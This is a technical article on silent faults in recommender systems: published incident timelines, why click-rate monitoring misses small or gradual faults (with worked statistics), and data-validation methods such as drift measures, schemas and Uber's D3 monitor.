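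Unity estimated the cost at about $110 million in 2022 and expected about 60% of it in the second quarter, 30% in the third and 10% in the fourth. The estimate includes nothing for February and March, although Unity says the problems had already reduced revenue by then, so it mostly describes the cost of recovery. It also includes sales lost because Unity delayed new products while its engineers worked on the repairs, so it does not measure how much worse the ads became.

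On its next quarterly call, Unity said it had solved the data problems, according to Statementdog's transcript, *(U) 2022 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2022). But it still lowered its revenue forecast for the year because sales were recovering more slowly than it had expected. Unity (2022) reported total second-quarter revenue of $297.0 million, up 9% from a year earlier. Revenue from its development tools had grown by 66% to $121 million, so all other revenue must have fallen by about 12%. Unity blamed the slow recovery partly on the wider economy and partly on the difficulty of forecasting a turnaround, so it is impossible to say how much of that fall came from the faults.

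"Fixed" can refer to several dates. Unity stopped using the bad data, later trained better models, and recovered its revenue later still. For players, the relevant date is when the models again chose the ads Unity intended, but the company does not give that date.

### Fault or design change?

On 13 July 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that the company would show people's posts more often to their mutuals, the accounts they follow that also follow them back. He wrote that his team had noticed this data "was missing from the algo", and that people's friends had therefore appeared less in their replies, as Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) reports. This sounds like the kind of missing feature that causes silent errors, because the recommender kept filling the replies section, but with more strangers than before.

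The announcement is also consistent with a design change. Bier called the update "a small tweak". *Crypto Twitter is back*, an article on the cryptocurrency site Protos, says the signal had been "downranked", which suggests that the system still had the data but gave it less weight. A code change may have accidentally cut off the data, which would be a silent error. X may instead have removed the data or reduced its weight on purpose, then reversed that decision. Or the algorithm may never have used the data, in which case the update added a new feature. X has not said which of these happened.

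According to Protos, X began testing the change on a Friday and released it late on a Monday, but neither article says when the data went missing, so it is unclear how long the error lasted. Bier said that apart from giving feedback he had not significantly changed the algorithm since he joined, and he placed the responsibility mostly on xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Crypto users had complained for months that X was hiding their posts. Those complaints might have been an early sign of the missing data, or they might have been about other changes, including one X made in January.

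Bier reported that the update increased replies by 3.15%, original posts by 1.8% and the reach of small accounts by 1.19%. He later said that users were sending double the average number of posts and replies. This doubling is hard to reconcile with the earlier figures unless it describes a brief burst of excitement after the announcement. The increases do not show whether there was a fault, because a good design change could have had the same effect.

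In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had become worse. These complaints had a similar mixture of causes, but Anthropic published enough to separate them. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. Anthropic made the first deliberately on 4 March, when it reduced how much the assistant reasons by default because some users were waiting too long for answers. It reversed the decision on 7 April after users said they preferred better answers.

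The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. The software should have cleared old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but it kept clearing it at every later turn, so the assistant seemed forgetful. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause and released a fix on 10 April, 15 days after the bug appeared. The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to write shorter answers. Anthropic withdrew it four days later because it reduced the quality of the code.

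All three problems made the assistant seem worse to users. Only the first was entirely a design choice, because Anthropic had expected slightly weaker answers and accepted them in exchange for speed. The first therefore does not count as a silent error, although it lasted 34 days, longer than either of the others.

### The dates side by side

The table covers the main incidents at software companies. "Not stated" means that the company or outlet gives no date.

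| Case | Fault introduced | First effect | Noticed | Fixed | Known duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's fare data (pricing model) | Not stated | Not stated | After 45 days, by a data scientist | Not stated | 45 days until someone noticed |
| Google Play's table, from Zinkevich | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 6 months without an update |
| App with about 20 models, from Shankar and Parameswaran | Not stated | Not stated | After weeks, through a drop in accuracy | Not stated | Weeks without a successful run |
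| Facebook's feed, from The Verge | 2019 | October 2021 (first noticeable effect) | October 2021, by engineers | 11 March 2022 | 131 to 161 days from noticing to fixing |
| Unity's ad targeting | Not stated | By February 2022 | Not stated; announced in May 2022 | Not stated; data problem solved by the second-quarter call | At least February to May 2022 |
| Anthropic's first bug (AI assistant) | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2025 | Early August by users, late August by the company | 4 to 18 September 2025 | 30 days until the first fix, 44 until the last |
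| Replies on X, from Engadget (possibly a design change) | Not stated | Not stated | By 13 July 2026 | 13 July 2026 | Not stated |

The entries in the last column measure different things, so their average would not be meaningful. Uber's 45 days end when someone notices the fault, which is roughly when Facebook's 131 to 161 days begin. Google Play's six months is the age of a data table, and the old data probably did little harm at first. Only the Facebook and Anthropic cases have enough dates to separate the time taken to detect the error from the time taken to diagnose it, and in both cases these times depend on what counts as the first effect or as noticing.

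### Why no typical duration follows

Even with complete dates, these cases would not show how long a typical silent error lasts, because they are not a random sample. Uber described its missing fare data to explain why it had built a monitoring system, and an error that lasted 45 days justifies such a system better than one that lasted a few hours. Zinkevich needed a memorable example for a rule about silent failures. Unity had to explain a revenue problem to its investors. The Facebook case became public because The Verge obtained an internal report, and a minor fault repaired within a day would probably not have led to such a report or interested a journalist.

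Engineers are also more likely to find long errors than short ones. Suppose the tent shop has 52 silent errors in a year, of which 50 last two days each and two last 180 days each. The short errors add up to 100 days and the long ones to 360. If an engineer inspects the whole system on a random day, any error she finds has a 78% chance (360 out of 460) of being a long one, even though long errors make up only 4% of the total. This effect applies to stale tables that engineers discover by chance, as may have happened at Google Play.

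Undiscovered errors create a bias in the other direction. They have no end date, so they cannot appear in any table of durations, and some may have been running for years. Facebook's bug existed for at least 21 months before it had a noticeable effect. If that effect had remained small, or if Facebook had replaced the faulty code for some other reason, the bug might never have been recorded. Similarly, a shop that replaces its recommender and sees sales rise will probably credit the new model, even if part of the gain comes from removing a fault in the old one.

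These biases have opposite effects and nobody has measured either, so the true average duration could be shorter or longer than the published cases suggest. Uber's comparison of partial and complete data losses is more informative than any single case because it draws on a year of incidents, including ones not interesting enough to publish on their own. But it comes from one company, covers datasets in general, and also leaves out errors that nobody found.

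A company could avoid part of this problem by planting small, harmless faults in its own recommender and recording how long its staff took to notice each one. It would then know when each fault started and could count the faults nobody found. None of the companies in the table reports having done this.

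## Why the usual warning signs stay quiet

A team can check its click rate every morning and still miss a silent error for months. Feedback is incomplete and often late. The overall click rate also includes many people the fault doesn't affect, and other events change it more than the fault does. People who receive worse recommendations seldom complain, because they don't know what they should have seen.

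### Nobody has the correct list

A programmer testing code that adds sales tax to a price knows what the answer should be. Software testers call a means of telling right answers from wrong ones an oracle, and *Metamorphic Evaluation of ChatGPT as a Recommender System* (2024) names the lack of one as a primary challenge in evaluating recommenders. Nobody can write down the twelve products the tent buyer ought to see, so no program can check her list against them.

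Teams usually test a model by hiding part of their historical data during training and checking how well the model predicts it. A model can pass that test and still rank badly the next day because a feature has gone missing from the live data. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) mentions an argument that the end user is the only possible oracle, meaning the only source that can determine whether an output is correct. If that is right, a shop can't know whether a list of recommendations was good until customers have reacted to it.

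Those reactions cover only what the shop showed. Shankar and Parameswaran point out that many systems get feedback on only a few predictions because users see only a few. Suppose a row shows twelve products, and a fault moves a sleeping bag from third place to fortieth. A shopper who wanted the sleeping bag can't click on it, so the logs contain no sign that she wanted it. They record only how she responded to the product that took its place, and she may well click on that instead.

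### Feedback that arrives late

Clicks come quickly, but purchases can take much longer. Using a public dataset from Criteo, an advertising company, *MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the time from a person's first view of an ad to a conversion, which is a purchase or another action the advertiser wants.

| Time since the first view | Share of conversions | Running total |
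|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 day | 45.6% | 45.6% |
| 1 to 4 days | 23.1% | 68.7% |
| 4 to 8 days | 18.7% | 87.4% |
| 8 to 12 days | 12.6% | 100% |

The real delays are longer than this, because the researchers left out conversions that took more than 12 days. Delays also differ greatly between businesses. On two other websites in the same study, 78% and 87% of conversions came within 20 minutes of the start of a visit, and all came within a day.

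A team can check before the last purchase comes in by comparing the number of purchases made within a day of Monday's ads with the same figure for earlier Mondays. With delays like Criteo's, however, it would count fewer than half of the purchases, so chance would affect the figure more. It would also learn nothing yet about people who take a week to decide.

Even a purchase isn't final, because the customer may return the product. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 million ad clicks on Taobao, a Chinese shopping app, and notes that refunds can come weeks after the purchase. Products that people bought more readily generally had lower refund rates, but the rate rose again in the top group. A fault that pushed products in that top group up the list could raise sales for days before the refunds arrived. We can't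 tell from the sample how often this would happen, because the researchers deliberately included extra users with high refund rates.

Delays can also be uneven. Shankar and Parameswaran give the example of a power cut in one New York neighbourhood that stops taxis there from uploading their meter data, so the day's accuracy figure leaves out that neighbourhood. Similarly, if a faulty release of a shopping app also delayed its own logs, the affected shoppers would be missing from the shop's figures, and the remaining figures would look normal.

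### How a total hides a small slice

Even if all feedback arrived at once, a fault that affects few people would barely change the total. The following example is constructed. A shop has a click rate of 5%, which means that shoppers click on a recommendation in 5% of sessions. A fault halves the rate to 2.5% in 2% of sessions and leaves the others unchanged. The new total is:

0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 2.5% = 4.90% + 0.05% = 4.95%

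The shop has lost half of its clicks in the affected sessions, but the total has fallen by only 0.05 percentage points.

Suppose that the total normally varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, so that it lies within 0.15 points of its average on about two days in three. The drop is a third of that, too small to recognise in one day's figure. An average over several days is more reliable because the good and bad days partly cancel out. Its standard error, the typical distance between such an average and the true value, is 0.15 / √n after n days. A cautious team might wait until the drop is three times the standard error:

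0.05 = 3 × 0.15 / √n

√n = 0.45 / 0.05 = 9

n = 81 days

Even after 81 days, the team has only a 50% chance of detecting the drop. The expected drop equals the threshold, so random variation puts the measured drop below it half the time. For a 90% chance, the team would need about 165 days.

The affected slice shows the fault in a single day. If the shop has a million sessions a day, the slice has 20,000. The team expects 1,000 clicks from them and gets about 500. The standard error of a 5% click rate over 20,000 sessions is:

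√(0.05 × 0.95 / 20,000) = 0.00154, or about 0.15 points

The drop of 2.5 points is about 16 times the standard error. This standard error includes only chance, and the slice's usual click rate may also change from day to day. But even if those changes had a standard deviation of 0.45 points, three times that of the total, the drop would still be more than five times the combined standard deviation.

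More traffic would hardly help the team that watches only the total. With a million sessions a day, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.02 points. Most of the 0.15-point variation must therefore come from real changes in what shoppers do, which more traffic would not average out.

### Which assumptions matter

The general formula for the number of days is:

n = (3 × daily standard deviation / (share of sessions affected × drop in those sessions))²

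Because of the square, a fault that affects half as many sessions takes four times as long to show. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Days until the drop is three standard errors |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| The daily standard deviation is 0.05 points | 9 |
| The fault affects 1% of sessions | 324 |
| The fault affects 0.1% of sessions | 32,400 (about 89 years) |
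| Each day resembles the one before, with a correlation of 0.5 | About 243 |
| The team estimates the normal rate from the previous 365 days | About 104 |
| The team estimates the normal rate from the previous 90 days | 810 |
| The team estimates the normal rate from the previous 81 days or fewer | Never |

The 0.1% row corresponds to one faulty machine in a thousand, as in the earlier example of a chip that miscalculates. The correlation row matters because daily values are rarely independent. If Tuesday's value is high because Monday's was, it adds less information than an unrelated day's value would.

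In the last three rows, the team doesn't know that the normal rate is exactly 5% and has to estimate it from past data, as it would in practice. The estimate has its own error, so with m days of history, the standard error becomes 0.15 × √(1/n + 1/m). This can't fall below 0.15 / √m however long the team waits, and with 81 days of history, that limit is a third of the drop. A history of 90 days is realistic. D3, the data monitor at Uber, starts with statistics for the past 90 days, although it tracks columns of data rather than click rates.

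The 81-day figure also depends on the team averaging over exactly the days since the fault began. A team that doesn't know when that was and always looks at the latest 30 days would see an average drop of only 1.8 standard errors.

Checking a slice of the data finds an error quickly only if it is the right slice. Uber says its data problems often begin when a bug ships with a new app version or a launch in one city. The overall figures for a column then show no drift, while the figures for that city or version change sharply. Uber's drift detector, D3, therefore checks each city and each combination of app version and operating system separately.

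Other faults aren't confined to one city. When the engineer renamed "camping" to "outdoor", the affected shoppers shared a favourite category but were spread across cities. If they make up 2% of sessions everywhere, the click rate falls to 4.95% in each city, and the chart for any one city is noisier than the chart for the whole shop.

### Season, promotions and news

The daily variation of 0.15 points is also a simplification, since much of a shop's variation comes in large, irregular movements. Suppose the fault begins on the first day of a sale that would have lifted the click rate from 5% to 5.4% everywhere. With the fault, the overall rate is 5.35%, and the team sees a successful week. When the sale ends and the rate falls to 4.95%, the end of the sale is the obvious explanation.

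Rates also change within a day. On the three days that Luo and colleagues sampled from Taobao, the share of clicks that led to a purchase varied from hour to hour and fell substantially between midnight and four in the morning. A sensible alarm accounts for these patterns by comparing each hour with the same hour on earlier days. That comparison can't account for a news event or a competitor's price cut, because these don't happen on a regular schedule.

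Seasonal changes also cause problems for checks on the inputs. A common method is to run a statistical test of whether each feature's live values still have the same distribution as its training values. Shankar and Parameswaran warn that with thousands of features and seasonal changes, such tests may miss real shifts or set off so many alerts that engineers start ignoring them. On large datasets, the tests also find differences that are statistically significant but too small to matter.

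Teams respond to frequent false alarms by silencing some alerts, and they can then miss real errors. Uber found that many of its data series were naturally noisy and triggered a lot of alerts. It now runs a diagnostic job to identify the series that are hardest to predict, and switches off their alerts. A fault in one of those series would go unnoticed unless it showed up somewhere else.

### Baselines that move with the fault

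Many alarms compare today's figure with recent ones so that ordinary growth or seasonal changes don't set them off. But a gradual fault lowers the recent figures too, so the difference can be too small to trigger an alarm.

Suppose the invented shop has a stale table like the one at Google Play, and its click rate falls steadily by 2%, from 5% to 4.9%, over 180 days. It loses about 0.00056 percentage points a day. An alarm that compares each day with the average of the previous 28 days would measure a gap of only 0.008 points, because the data in that average is 14.5 days old on average. The gap is the same size in the sixth month as in the second, although the total loss has grown to 0.1 points. The click rate has a daily standard deviation of 0.15 points, so no practical threshold would detect such a small gap.

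Comparing the figure with the same week last year would show the full loss, but the shop will have changed its prices, products and page design since then, and any of these could explain a difference of 0.1 points.

A sudden fault can be missed in a similar way. In the dilution example, the total falls from 5% to 4.95% overnight. The gap disappears after 28 days, because the comparison period then contains only days with the fault, but a drop this small takes 81 days to stand out even when the team knows the normal rate.

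Uber's monitor has the same risk because its forecasting model adjusts to changing trends and seasons. Uber's engineers partly addressed this by letting staff mark each alert as true or false. When staff mark an alert as true, the model leaves the bad values out of later forecasts. But this protects the baseline only from confirmed errors. If an error never triggers an alert, its values stay in the history and affect what the model treats as normal.

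### Retraining on corrupted logs

Retraining can also hide a fault. Suppose the model predicts a click rate of 5% in the affected slice, but shoppers there now click in only 2.5% of sessions. A team that compares predictions with clicks in that slice would see a large gap. If the shop then retrains the model on logs from the faulty period, the model learns to predict 2.5% and the gap closes, but the shoppers still get the worse list.

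Retraining can also change which features the model relies on. If the server fills in 0 for match on every request, a model trained only on those logs can't learn anything from match, because the value is the same for products people click and products they don't. The new model will rely on popularity instead. When an engineer restores match, the lists may hardly improve until the shop trains another model on good data, so she might conclude that the missing feature was harmless.

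Tests on past data may not expose the problem either. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) points out that such tests favour recommenders similar to the one that produced the logs. During the fault, the shop showed phone chargers first, and some people clicked on them. A repaired model that puts sleeping bags first would score poorly on those logs, because few shoppers had a chance to click on a sleeping bag.

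Chaney and colleagues also used a simulation to study how repeated retraining affects users. They created 100 artificial users, each of whom chose one item per round and was more likely to choose items near the top of the list. The researchers knew how much each user would like each item, but the recommenders had no access to this information. In one version, each recommender trained once after 50 rounds and then ran for another 50. In the other, the simulation ran for ten rounds without a model, and each recommender then retrained in each of the next 90. The researchers repeated each simulation ten times with different random starting conditions.

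To measure how alike users had become, the researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and calculated the share of their combined items that both had chosen. They compared this with the share under perfect recommendations. After a single training, users became slightly more alike than they would have been under perfect recommendations, then returned to that level. With repeated retraining, they kept becoming more alike without a corresponding gain in how much they liked their items. This happened with every method except random recommendations. The users who got the least suitable items were generally those whose choices had become most like their neighbours'.

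Other simulations gave broadly similar results. *T-RECS* (2021) also found that users became much more alike when models trained repeatedly. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) used Amazon shopping data and found that each person bought a wider range of products, but demand across all shoppers became concentrated on a few popular items. In some settings in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022), however, a recommender that learned from its own output made users no more alike than one that learned from randomly chosen data.

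Evidence from live systems is harder to get. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) attributes this to limited access to companies' data, short observation periods and results that are hard to reproduce. Chaney and colleagues' simulation supports the general claim that a recommender's output can shape its next model and make users worse off. But the simulated recommenders worked as designed, so the simulation doesn't measure how quickly a model would absorb a software fault.

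### What users notice

User complaints are unlikely to make up for weak alarms, because each user sees only one list and has nothing to compare it with. A shopper who is recommended phone chargers instead of sleeping bags may think the shop has a poor range of camping gear, or that its recommendations were never very good.

People often accept poor advice even when a better option is in front of them. *Algorithm Overdependence* reports five experiments on this. In the first, 157 participants each chose one of six portable phone chargers. Two were clearly inferior because each had an otherwise identical alternative that was cheaper or held more charge. Some participants answered questions about their habits and then saw recommendations supposedly based on their answers, but the researchers had decided at random whether to recommend the inferior chargers or the better ones.

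| What the researchers recommended | Participants who chose an inferior charger | Average confidence in the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1% | 73% |
| Better chargers | 8.3% | 74% |
| Inferior chargers | 49% | 69% |

The small differences in average confidence were not statistically significant, so asking people how sure they felt would have been a poor way to find the bad recommendations. But the people who chose an inferior charger reported less confidence than the others (65% compared with 74%), which suggests that some of them had doubts.

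Real buyers might take more care than the participants, who were mostly young and took part for course credit. But a faulty recommender would be harder to catch than this one, because it can remove the better product from the page altogether, whereas here the better charger was on the same screen.

Over-reliance also makes a fault harder to see in the outcome metrics. The click rate would collapse and prompt an investigation if people rejected every bad recommendation, but if half of them accept it, many of the clicks and purchases continue. How often people accept bad recommendations is uncertain, because *Algorithm Overdependence* also cites earlier experiments in which people reacted against an inferior recommendation and chose the better product more often.

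Another experiment, in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026), tested whether people can recognise the better of two recommenders after using both. Participants chose from lists of lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10 with different probabilities. Schleef first measured each person's attitude to risk. One algorithm then selected and ordered the lotteries purely by their value to that person, while the other also favoured lotteries that were cheap for an imaginary platform to provide. Participants knew that different algorithms had produced the lists. They chose lotteries with lower expected payouts when they used the biased algorithm.

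After ten rounds with each algorithm, participants could pay to increase their chance of getting a particular one for the last ten rounds. On average, they were willing to pay something for the better algorithm, so they had some sense of its quality. But the amount had little to do with how much they each stood to gain. Ten rounds is a short time, and the second algorithm was deliberately biased rather than broken. Still, participants had used both algorithms and knew they differed, two advantages that a shop's customers usually lack.

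Customers' standards may also change. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems*, an article by researchers about their own work, says that recommendations shape people's preferences as well as reflect them. If so, some customers may come to like what a faulty recommender gives them, and their clicks and ratings will understate the harm.

### What staff notice

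Employees know more about the system than customers do, but they also see mostly their own recommendations. If 20 employees open the shop's home page on the day the fault begins, and each has a 2% chance of being in the affected slice, there is a 33% chance that at least one of them gets a worse list. That person would still have to recognise a fault from a single row of real, reasonable products. Employees are also an unusual sample because they may live in the same city and use the newest version of the app, in which case a fault may affect nearly all of them or none.

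Some companies keep a "human in the loop" to check data or recommendations. Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* that these reviewers may fail to stop cascade failures, in which several apparently trivial faults combine into a larger one. For example, a reviewer might misjudge some data, and the recommender might then make a poor association that looks appropriate at first but leads to worse and worse recommendations. They also argue that a long run of poor recommendations can speed up this process.

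This account of how small errors grow is plausible, but the three-page paper argues for it without an experiment, data of its own or a measured case of a recommender that failed this way. Its examples from education, social media and online shopping describe conditions in which oversight might fail.

Kennedy and colleagues report that human overseers gave correct oversight only about half the time. The figure comes from a 2025 report on discrimination by Gaudeul and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which studied decisions made with the help of algorithms. Kennedy and colleagues attribute the lapses mainly to people who put their organisation's goals ahead of principles for responsible AI. That is a different problem from failing to notice a silent error, so a shop can't use the figure to estimate how many faults its reviewers would miss. An overseer who puts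 the organisation first still knows there is a decision to make, but a reviewer who sees twelve sensible products may have no reason to suspect anything.

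## First view: check the data before the model uses it

A shop has no correct list to check its recommendations against, but it can easily compare its data with last week's. Supporters of data checks argue that most silent errors begin upstream, in the tables and jobs that supply the model, and that this comparison reveals a broken column on the day it breaks, long before users react.

The renamed product category shows how large the advantage of checking data can be. Suppose the feature "favourite category" is normally blank in 10% of sessions, mostly those of new visitors, with a daily standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. After the renaming, the weekly job blanks the feature for campers, who make up 2% of sessions, and the share of blanks rises to 12%, a jump of ten standard deviations. Even a crude alarm would catch this the same day. If the campers then click half as often, a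 team watching only the overall click rate would need 81 days for a 50% chance of noticing, as calculated earlier. These figures are invented, and the example favours data checks because this fault leaves blanks.

The claim that most silent errors begin upstream is plausible, but it rests more on experience than on counts of errors. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* attributes "many" severe incidents to upstream data changes. In *PrismaDV*, Chen, Phani and Schelter (2026) call data errors a major reason live models get worse without anyone noticing. According to Feast, an open-source project for storing features and supplying them to models, the problem tends to grow because each new data source can improve a model's predictions but also adds another system that can fail.

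### What the checks compare

Some checks apply to a whole table. Uber (2021) measures freshness by the delay after which a table is 99.9% complete, which is stricter than checking when a job last wrote to it. To measure completeness, Uber divides the number of rows in a table by the number in the table that feeds it. It also looks for duplicate rows and compares copies of the same table in two data centres. A simple rule might require today's row count to be within 1% of the count a week ago.

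Other checks look at individual columns, or at whether two systems agree. In the invented shop, the main ones might look like this:

| Check | What the shop would measure | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness | The age of the latest purchase in the table | A refresh job has stopped |
| Row count | Today's sessions against last week's | A new app version no longer logs some sessions |
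| Share of blanks | Rows without a favourite category | A job does not recognise a renamed category |
| Percentiles | The distance to a store that half of shoppers are below, and the distance that 99% are below | A supplier has switched from miles to kilometres |
| Category shares | The share of shoppers in each favourite category | A bug assigns too many people to one category |
| Agreement between tables | Orders in one table against payments in another | A faulty job drops some orders |
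| Live against training | The same shopper's features from both pipelines | Training-serving skew |

*Applying Deep Learning to Ads Conversion Prediction in Last Mile Delivery Marketplace* shows how the last check can identify the real cause when there is more than one possibility. The AUC of a new ad model at a delivery company differed by 4.3% between live use and offline tests. The training data was three months old when the live test began, which could have explained the difference. Another possible cause was that the engineers had trained the model on values calculated offline for many new features, because the live system had not been logging them.

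To separate the two explanations, *Applying Deep Learning to Ads Conversion Prediction in Last Mile Delivery Marketplace* (2025) compares two versions of the evaluation data from the same period. The model's relative AUC was −1.80% with features from the live logs and +2.45% with features calculated offline. This gap of 4.25 points almost matches the original discrepancy, so the engineers concluded that the feature calculations were the main cause. The discrepancy is 0.76% in the latest version of the model.

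A failed check can also stop bad data from spreading. Uber's pipeline software can suspend a job when its input tables fail their checks. The model then continues with older data, which for a day or two is usually less harmful than broken data. But if the check was wrong and nobody overrides it, the suspension itself leaves a table stale.

### Measuring how far a column has moved

Percentiles and category shares produce many numbers per column. A drift measure reduces them to one. The population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring, sorts values into bins and compares the share of values in each bin at two times:

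PSI = Σ (live share − training share) × ln(live share / training share)

Both factors are positive when a bin's share has grown and negative when it has shrunk, so every change adds to the total. Two identical distributions give 0. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) describes an alarm threshold of 0.2 as the standard industry setting.

Suppose the shop's model uses the distance to the nearest store, and the maps supplier switches from miles to kilometres. The value for a shopper 1.5 miles from a store changes from 1.5 to 2.4, which puts the shopper in the next bin up.

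| Recorded distance | Training share | Live share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 40% | 25% | −0.15 × ln(0.625) = 0.071 |
| 2 to 5 | 30% | 26% | −0.04 × ln(0.867) = 0.006 |
| 5 to 10 | 20% | 24% | 0.04 × ln(1.2) = 0.007 |
| Over 10 | 10% | 25% | 0.15 × ln(2.5) = 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.221 |

The total is just above 0.2, so the alarm goes off even though each distance looks normal on its own.

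PSI works less well for the renamed category. The share of blanks rises from 10% to 12%, which adds only 0.02 × ln(1.2), or 0.004, to the PSI. The share of campers falls from 2% to zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the software has to substitute a tiny share. If it uses 0.01%, the PSI is 0.11 and the alarm doesn't go off. If it uses 0.0001%, the PSI is 0.202 and the alarm does go off. The result therefore depends on a setting that few people would think to examine. A direct check on the share of blanks catches the fault easily.

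PSI can also raise an alarm when nothing has changed. With ten bins and a large training set, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9 / n for a sample of n rows. That is 0.18 for 50 rows, which is close to the threshold, and 0.045 for 200 rows. Singh tested this by drawing 30 daily samples from an unchanged public dataset about adults' incomes. PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 rows a day, on about 12 days with 150 rows, and on none with 300.

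Singh recommends the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, as a more reliable default. It gave false alarms on an average of at most 0.4 days out of 30. This is surprisingly few, because a test at the 5% level should give a false alarm on about 1.5 days in 30, even for one column. Singh also writes that a stricter threshold substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results show the same number with and without it. The PSI result is easier to trust because it agrees with the theory.

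### Schemas and checks written from code

A schema states in advance what each column should contain, whereas drift measures compare data with the past. The shop's schema might require "favourite category" to be one of 40 known names and blank in at most 11% of rows, and "price" to be a number above zero. Software checks each new batch against the schema and reports any violations. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a validation system that hundreds of product teams at Google use to check several petabytes of live data a day.

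Writing such rules for hundreds of columns is tedious, so tools such as Google's TensorFlow Data Validation and Amazon's Deequ examine a sample of the data and suggest rules for engineers to edit. Chen and colleagues point out that the suggestions are often too strict or too general, and that teams tend to add good rules only after an incident. In their invented example, a travel company's automatically generated rules reject the unfamiliar but valid location code "GER". Because the tool examined the data but not the programs that use it, the rules also accept a completed booking with no email address, which crashes the program that sends discount notices.

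PrismaDV, by Chen and colleagues, also examines the programs that use the data. A large language model identifies which columns a program uses, infers what the code assumes about them, and writes a check for each assumption. *Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026) describes an interactive version that shows engineers the lines of code behind each check.

In the shop, this method might catch the renamed category before any shopper gets a worse list. The weekly job handles "camping" but not "outdoor", so a check based on its code would reject the new name. A daily check would raise an alarm on 3 March, six days before the job wrote the first blanks.

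Chen and colleagues report that PrismaDV's F1 score was more than 20 points higher than those of strong existing methods on one benchmark and more than 26 points higher on another. F1 combines the share of real problems that a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. But the researchers built both benchmarks, and the larger one covers 60 programs and five public datasets, so the results don't show how well PrismaDV would work in a live recommender.

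False alarms matter more when a failed check stops a pipeline. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method designed to reduce false alarms. In a case study at a large technology company, the method's precision (the share of alarms that were correct) averaged 2.1 times that of an earlier method.

### How Uber's D3 works

Uber built D3 to find partial losses of data, which had taken five times as long to detect as complete losses. The company has more than 1,000 important ("tier 1") datasets, averaging over 50 columns each. Uber estimates that setting up column checks by hand would take thousands of person-weeks, and fixed limits would soon be out of date because its data has trends and seasonal patterns.

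When Uber adds a dataset, D3 selects the columns that staff use most and chooses statistics to suit each type of data, such as the share of blanks or several percentiles. A one-off job calculates these statistics for each of the past 90 days, and a daily job then adds the latest values. Prophet, a forecasting program from Meta, uses this history to predict a range for each statistic, allowing for trends and seasonal patterns. Uber widens the range to reduce false alarms, and D3 alerts an engineer if the day's value falls outside the widened range.

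Suppose a fare component is normally blank in 2% of sessions, and the alert limits for today are 1.2% and 2.8%. A new version of the app, which accounts for 1% of sessions, leaves the component blank in 12% of them. The overall share becomes:

0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 12% = 2.1%

This is well within the limits, but D3 also checks each city and app version separately, and 12% stands out in the figures for the new version. Staff feedback on alerts keeps confirmed errors out of later forecasts.

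Uber reports that after it began monitoring more than 300 datasets, the average detection time fell to two days, a more than 20-fold improvement. The baseline appears to be the fare-data error that took 45 days to find, since 45 divided by two is 22.5. If so, Uber compared an average with a single incident that it had chosen to illustrate the problem. The average also can't include faults that nobody has found, and it may be based on few cases, since Uber mentions only "more than 6 production issues".

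The same account puts D3's accuracy at 95.23% on one type of table but doesn't define accuracy. Even so, Uber publishes more than most. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 contained no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production.

Uber's *uVitals* (2023) compares forecasting methods for a monitor other than D3. On a seasonal measure of payments, Prophet found 94% of the known anomalies, and 68% of its alarms were correct. On a measure without a seasonal pattern, all its alarms were correct, but it found only 33% of the anomalies. D3 uses Prophet by default, so it may miss many faults in columns with no seasonal pattern, though the test used payment figures and D3 may perform differently on the columns it monitors.

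In 2023, D3 could monitor only tables that Uber divided by date and updated at least daily, which excluded many tables of reference data. Uber planned to compare live features with training data but did not yet do so. By 2025 it had a tool called Hue that makes this comparison and, according to the company, reveals anomalies within minutes. The main change since D3 is that Uber now checks the values the model receives in live use, as well as the tables behind them. Its engineers also cut D3's average computing cost per dataset from $1.50 to one cent by combining database queries.

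### The cost of watching every slice

The app-version example shows why slices are useful, but each extra slice is another chance for a false alarm. When uVitals began monitoring gross bookings in 2,000 cities, it raised 232 alerts in ten days. Uber's staff judged 11 of them to be genuine and the other 95% to be noise. If the monitor checked each city once a day, it made 20,000 checks and raised a false alarm in about 1% of them. That would be a low rate for a single chart, but across 2,000 cities it produced about 22 false alarms a day.

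Most of the noise came from cities with little traffic. Uber sorted the cities into three tiers by traffic and used the tiers to filter the alerts, which left only the 11 genuine ones. Bookings are an outcome, not an input, but Singh's simulation shows that small samples cause the same problem in a column of features.

Such a filter gives people in small cities less protection. A shop could instead combine data from several small towns, or collect data for longer before each check. A town with 50 sessions a day provides 200 rows in four days, which was enough to avoid most of PSI's false alarms in Singh's simulation. A fault there would take up to four days to appear in a full sample, but this is still much faster than waiting for the overall click rate to fall.

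### Which columns matter to the model

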